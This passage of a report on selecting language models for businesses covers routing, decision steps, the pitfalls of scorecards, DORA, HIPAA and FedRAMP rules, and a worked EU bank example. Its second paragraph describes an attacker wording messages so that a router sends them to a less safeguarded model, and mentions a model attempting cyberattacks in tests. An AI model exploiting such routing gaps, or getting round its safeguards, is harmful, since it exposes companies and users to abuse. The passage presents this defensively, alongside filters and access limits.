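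A router that sorts messages by their content will sometimes send private data to the wrong place. Suppose 2,000 enquiries a month mention a customer's health and the router recognises 98% of them. The other 40 go to a provider that the company hasn't approved for health data. A customer may also start with a question about a bill and mention an illness in the fourth message, after the first three have gone to the unapproved provider's model. It is safer to use the approved model by default and send other models only enquiries known to be harmless. The router reads every message, so its data terms need to be as strict as the strictest that apply to any of the models it uses.

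Safeguards can also differ between the models. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models used for comparison, and in the joint British and American tests, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. If a router sends short, simple messages to the less protected model, an attacker can learn to reach that model by writing such messages. The company therefore has to apply its own filter before the router and put the same limits on every model's access to the billing system.

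Each additional model also has its own updates, retirement date and regression tests. The router needs retraining too, because a new version may do well on enquiries that the old one got wrong. According to *Evaluating Small Language Models for Front-Door Routing*, new releases make the best routing settings outdated within months. If replacing one of the two models costs $20,000 in engineering and expert time, as in the earlier example of a version change, a cascade that saves $3,000 a month takes almost seven months to recover that cost.

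## Combining requirements and preferences into one decision

By this stage the subscription company has test results, prices and contract terms that point in different directions. Siraj and Barbati (2026), in *When Is Smaller Greener?*, propose an order for working through them, which a deployer can follow in five steps:

1. Define the task, including how many steps it takes, what a mistake costs and whether anyone can undo it.
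2. List the requirements, and next to each one the law, contract or policy it comes from.
3. Remove every option that fails a requirement.
4. Discard any option that another one matches or beats on all the remaining measures.
5. Compare what is left by expected cost, counting errors and delay as well as the bill.

An option here is a specific combination of model, provider, service tier and contract. Requirements are worth checking early because reading a contract takes less work than running a trial.

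The number of steps in a task can change which model is best. In Siraj and Barbati's example, one model gets each step right 95% of the time and another 99%. On a 20-step task they finish 36% and 82% of attempts. Suppose the first model uses a tenth as much energy per call. If failed attempts are repeated until one succeeds, its advantage per finished task shrinks from ten times to about four, and at 60 steps it has gone. The two models break even at

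number of steps = ln(ratio of energy per call) / ln(ratio of success per step),

here ln 10 / ln(0.99 / 0.95), or about 56 steps. The same formula works for money. Siraj and Barbati tested the idea on 15 open-weight models and two artificial tasks, and their predicted break-even point fell within the observed range in 72 of 88 cases. It doesn't apply directly to actions such as closing an account, because repeating a failed attempt won't undo the damage.

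Step 4 is sometimes enough to decide between models. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) compared GPT-6 Luna with OpenAI Decisions, a service that runs on Luna and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of answers. They sorted texts by emotion equally well, and cost gave no reason to prefer either, but Decisions' median delay was about a fifth of Luna's. A company that only needs to sort enquiries would have little reason to keep Luna on its list. It would need to repeat the timing first, though, because Luna received more requests at once in the study, which may have slowed it.

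Uber's choice of a message filter, described earlier, fits the same steps. Three of the five models have median delays above Uber's time limit, which rules them out. Neither of the remaining two is better on every measure, so the choice depends on how harmful it is to block customers compared with missing attacks.

### Why a weighted scorecard misleads

Many organisations instead score each option out of 100 on each criterion, multiply the scores by their weights and add them up. In this invented example, the option outside Europe would break the law on data transfers.

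| | Weight | Outside Europe | In Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 50% | 95 | 70 |
| Speed | 30% | 90 | 60 |
| Data protection | 20% | 0 | 100 |
| Total | | 74.5 | 73.0 |

The illegal option wins, but moving two percentage points of weight from quality to data protection changes its total to 72.6 and the legal option's to 73.6, so the legal option wins instead. No weighting can reliably rule out the illegal option, because a large enough lead in quality and speed will always make up for a zero elsewhere. The UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) notes this property of weighted scores and suggests setting absolute minimums that eliminate options before scoring starts.

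Weights cause problems even when every option is legal. People tend to give the most weight to whatever sounds most important, a method the guide calls invalid. If all the remaining options resist between 96% and 98% of attacks in the company's test, security may deserve less weight than a price that varies tenfold. The guide recommends swing weighting, in which people judge how much it would matter to go from the worst level on each measure to the best. It also warns against ignoring anyone who answers "it depends". A team that cares about speed only when the answers are accurate can't express that with fixed weights.

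Adding a bad candidate can also change the winner. *MERCI Cards* (2026), a framework for choosing models in high-stakes fields, rescales each measure across the candidates, then subtracts weighted cost and delay from weighted quality. The usual way to rescale sets the lowest value to 0 and the highest to 1. Take the subscription company's models A (94% resolved, 5 cents) and B (90%, 2 cents), ignore delay, and give quality a weight of 0.6 and cost 0.4. A scores 0.2 and B scores 0. Now add a model that resolves only 60% of enquiries but costs 1 cent. A still scores 0.2, but B rises to 0.43, mainly because its quality now rescales to 0.88 instead of 0. Yet if each failure costs $6, A is still the cheapest of the three by a wide margin.

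When errors and delays have a plausible price, money is a better common scale than a weighted score. British government policy on public spending allows weighted scoring only for narrowing a long list of options. Shortlisted options must go through cost-benefit or cost-effectiveness analysis. Scorecards can still help people see where they disagree. *HugSelect* (2026), which ranks open models by a weighted sum, shows how much each measure contributed, and *MERCI Cards* lets teams replace the weights for cost and delay with hard limits.

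### How sector rules create requirements

Banks, hospitals and government agencies can't trade away some things that other companies can.

For banks in the EU, the main rule is the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. It requires a bank to check a technology supplier before signing, keep a register of these contracts and remain fully responsible for what the supplier does. Every contract must name the regions or countries where the service runs and where data is stored, and the supplier must give notice before changing them. If the service supports a "critical or important function", the contract must also include precise performance targets, rights of inspection and a transition period for leaving. The bank must also test its exit plan and tell its supervisor about the contract while it is still being planned.

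These articles require a bank to know where its data goes and to weigh the risk of relying on a supplier it can't easily replace. They don't require it to process data in Europe, demand zero data retention or use two providers. A compliance team that writes "DORA" next to "European processing only" is therefore probably recording the bank's own policy, which the bank can change.

The worry behind the act is reasonable. Outside suppliers caused a third of the technology failures covered by the first annual report under DORA (Walker, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*, 2026). In November 2026 the European Central Bank published research warning that reliance on a few AI providers could spread trouble between institutions even if they use AI for different tasks (EconoTimes, *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability*, 2026). Regulators directly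 oversee 19 critical suppliers, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. OpenAI and Anthropic aren't among them, but officials said on 2 December, without giving a timetable, that specialist AI developers would probably qualify in future (Business Quarter, *European regulators consider direct AI supervision*, 2026). Banks would keep their own duties even if regulators oversaw those developers directly.

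American hospitals need a business associate agreement, a contract that binds a supplier to HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. The US health department's guidance, quoted in Mintz's *HHS Publishes Guidance HIPAA and Cloud Computing* (2016), treats any cloud company that stores or processes patient records for a hospital as a business associate. JD Supra's *OCR Issues Guidance on HIPAA and Cloud Computing* adds that this holds even if the company stores only encrypted records and has no key. The article also mentions an enforcement case against an organisation that put the records of more than 3,000 people on a cloud server without such an agreement.

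A hospital has to screen functions as well as providers, because the agreement it signs may not cover every function. OpenAI's agreement excludes web search with live internet access. It can cover a version that searches only stored pages, if the hospital's account and project both have zero data retention.

The FedRAMP programme checks the security of cloud services for US federal agencies so that each agency doesn't have to do the whole check itself. In 2025 it introduced a priority route to speed up access to AI, and the entry rules are an example of screening. A service must meet every criterion on FedRAMP's list, and doing very well on some doesn't make up for missing another. The criteria include keeping customers' data separate, showing demand from at least five large agencies (or a recommendation from the government's council of chief information officers) and being ready for authorisation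 within two months. GSA, the agency that handles much federal purchasing, expected the first three authorisations in January 2026, at the Low security level (*AI in action*, 2025).

ChatGPT Enterprise and OpenAI's API now have FedRAMP authorisation at the Moderate level. OpenAI tells agencies that they can reuse the evidence in their own reviews, so an agency still has to decide whether the service suits its data. It also needs to check which certification the service has, because FedRAMP's marketplace has marked services certified under a pilot separately from those with full certification since 21 October 2026.

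### A European bank with three uses

Suppose a bank in the EU wants a telephone assistant for customers, an overnight review of confidential loan files, and a coding assistant for its engineers. Its policy requires European processing and zero data retention for anything that contains customer data. The table summarizes OpenAI's documentation of 23 November 2026 on some of the options.

| Option | Zero data retention | Processing in Europe |
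|---|---|---|
| Realtime voice models | Eligible | Yes, except for tracing |
| GPT-6.1 Sol in the Batch service | Not eligible | Yes |
| GPT-6.1 Sol through Responses, Standard or Flex tier | Eligible | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra through Responses, Fast mode or Ultrafast | Eligible | No |

The prices, volumes and trial results in the rest of the example are invented.

Two designs for the telephone assistant meet the requirements. One uses a realtime model that handles speech directly, with tracing (a debugging record) switched off. The other is the usual three-part chain, with a text model in the middle. In the bank's trial, the realtime model resolves 86% of calls and replies within a second. The three-part design resolves 89% of calls where the caller stays on the line, but it takes two seconds to reply, and 5% of callers hang up and have to speak to staff.

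Out of 50,000 calls a month, the realtime model leaves 7,000 to staff and the three-part design leaves 7,725. Each call handled by staff costs $6, so the realtime model saves $4,350 a month despite its lower score. If fewer than 3.4% of callers hung up on the slower three-part design, it would be the better choice, so the bank should measure the hang-up rate before making a one-second limit a requirement.

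The bank can't use the half-price Batch service for its loan files because its policy requires zero data retention, and Batch isn't eligible for that. Batch would otherwise suit this work, since nobody is waiting for the answers. If reviewing 4,000 files a month costs $2,000 at the standard rate, following the policy costs the bank $1,000 a month more than using Batch would.

The bank could reduce that in two ways. OpenAI's discount for background requests with an eight-hour window would bring the bill to $1,200, if OpenAI confirms that it offers them with European processing and the bank's lawyers accept that the answers stay on disk for a few minutes. Or the bank could relax its policy and use OpenAI's other retention setting, Modified Abuse Monitoring, which would let it use Batch in Europe, encrypt the stored files with a key it controls and delete them each morning. Some banks would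 find that good enough, but keeping the rule costs this bank at most $1,000 a month, which it can afford.

Accuracy matters far more than either discount. If GPT-6.1 Sol misses a problem in 2% of loan files and each miss costs $400 on average, the errors cost $32,000 a month. A model with a 1.5% miss rate would be worth up to $8,000 a month more.

**The coding assistant** isn't covered by the bank's policy on customer data, because the bank keeps that data out of its code and tests with made-up records. The bank can therefore consider GPT-6 Astra's fast tiers again. Programming tasks often take many steps, which favours a more reliable model. If Astra gets 99% of steps right and a cheaper model gets 98%, Astra finishes 55% of 60-step tasks and the cheaper model finishes 30%. When each failure takes $20 of an engineer's time, Astra is the better buy even if it costs almost $5 more per task.

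DORA still affects this choice, because the contract must name where the service runs. "Worldwide" is hard to reconcile with that requirement, so the bank could choose processing in the United States, which OpenAI supports even for Astra's Ultrafast mode. Code histories also contain engineers' names and email addresses, so the bank needs a legal basis for sending them there.

Each use gets a different model and set-up, but all three models come from OpenAI. If the telephone assistant and the loan review both support critical or important functions, DORA requires the bank to consider the risk of one supplier failing at both. Moving the coding assistant to another supplier would do little to reduce that risk. The bank could instead review the loan files with Claude Opus 5.5 on Amazon Bedrock, using EU routing, provided that AWS's terms meet the bank's retention rule. Suppose that costs $2,600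 a month instead of $2,000, and the model misses problems in 2.1% of files instead of 2%. A trial on a few hundred files can't distinguish those two rates, so the only disadvantage the bank can be sure of is the extra $600 a month, which is a modest price for not losing both services at once. If the bank stays with OpenAI for the loans, it can use the Claude set-up as the tested exit plan that DORA requires.

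### Who decides, and what to write down

The people who measure the options shouldn't also decide how much each result matters. The Government Analysis Function separates experts, who supply evidence about the options, from decision-makers, who supply preferences, and adds an independent reviewer. In the bank, lawyers and security staff would state the requirements, engineers would run the tests, and the head of the business unit would decide how much an error matters. Someone outside the project should check the result. For critical functions, the bank's management body has to review the risks regularly, so it can't leave the decision entirely to the engineers.

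Lawyers and security staff get blamed for a data leak but rarely for a slow or inaccurate assistant, so they have a reason to add requirements. Engineers have the opposite incentive, to leave requirements out. Recording a named owner and a source for each requirement makes it easier to spot those added or left out for these reasons.

Siraj and Barbati recommend recording the chosen model, the other options that survived the screening, and any weights used. The bank should also record the exact model version, tier and region, dated copies of the terms, the test results with their margins of error, and the requirement that each rejected option failed. Then, if OpenAI made Batch eligible for zero data retention, the bank could search its records for options rejected on that requirement and see that the loan review could become cheaper.

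The record should also state what would change the decision. For the telephone assistant, that is a hang-up rate below 3.4%. Other events should reopen a decision whatever the numbers:

- The provider changes its retention terms, processing locations or price, or announces a retirement date.
- A serious error, security breach or long outage occurs.
- The system gets a new tool, a new kind of data or a new group of users.
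- A court or regulator changes what is allowed.

Regulators can set short deadlines. In July 2026, the European Central Bank told banks to fix AI-related gaps in their cyber defences by 31 October (Pape, 2026, *ECB tells banks*). The order also covered the European units of American banks such as Citi and Goldman Sachs. A bank with good records could have found the affected systems in an afternoon.

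The bank shouldn't revisit every decision when a new model comes out, or it would never finish testing. A new model is worth a trial if the benefits could plausibly exceed the cost of switching, and the bank can catch slower changes with a yearly review.

### Does caution cost quality?

Strict screening can leave an organisation with a weaker model whose mistakes hurt the same people the rules are meant to protect. A patient may prefer a small risk that someone reads their file to a larger risk of a wrong diagnosis. The harm from a weaker model is easy to overlook because, unlike a data breach, an extra 1% of wrong answers usually doesn't make the news.

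Some organisations accept large losses of quality. In their study of the cost of running models in-house, Pan and colleagues include models that score within 20% of the best commercial ones, because they say companies accept small accuracy gaps in return for lower cost and better security. But a 20% gap is large. If the best model gets 94% right, one that scores a fifth lower gets 75% right and makes four times as many mistakes.

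Patel, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, give a worked case from the insurer John Hancock. They tested eleven systems on reading 750 artificial bank cheques, then imagined a company that needs to read 100,000 documents a month on its own machines, each within five seconds. Requiring the company's own machines rules out every commercial service. The two most accurate remaining models, which read all four fields correctly on about 88% of cheques, miss the time limit on the cheap chip assumed. Another model produces unusable output too often. The only model left reads all four fields correctly on 47% of cheques and costs $23,800 a year.

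Dropping the location rule alone would change nothing, because every commercial option exceeds the five-second limit. Patel and colleagues write that a commercial service at $11,600 would win without that rule, but they estimate that it takes up to 25 seconds. The time limit and the cheap chip together rule out both of the accurate models. On a faster chip, both would pass, and the company could nearly double the share of cheques it reads correctly while still following the location rule.

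A team can test any list of requirements by removing them one at a time and checking whether a better option appears. Suppose the bank's board also banned American providers for the loan review, and the best model the bank could run itself missed problems in 2.5% of files and cost $5,000 a month. The total would rise from $34,000 to $45,000 a month, so the ban would cost $11,000 a month. The board may still want the ban, but it should know that cost. If the requirement comes from a law, the savings can't justify breaking it, but the bank can use the calculation to decide how much to spend on a lawful alternative, such as removing names from the files before sending them.

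The requirements should also include a minimum standard of accuracy, and the options should include leaving the work to staff. Then a weak model won't be chosen just because it is the only one left. If that model makes more costly mistakes than the bank's loan officers, the bank should keep using the loan officers.

Caution doesn't always mean lower quality, either. In the cheque test, the two best models that a company could run itself, after training on about 3,000 examples, beat every commercial service. The best commercial service got all four fields right on only 45% of cheques. The comparison favours the trained models, since the commercial ones date from 2025 and had no training on the task. The trained models were also fragile. All the training cheques had dates in 2024, and when the researchers gave one of the two models 400 Indian-style cheques, it read every date as "06/05/2024".

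The objection is strongest when nobody has traced a requirement to a law or estimated its effects. For example, the organisation that kept Claude Code in London had to give its engineers models that were several versions behind. Its compliance team may have had good reasons, but AWS's account includes only the rule, not what risk it reduced or how much it slowed the engineers.
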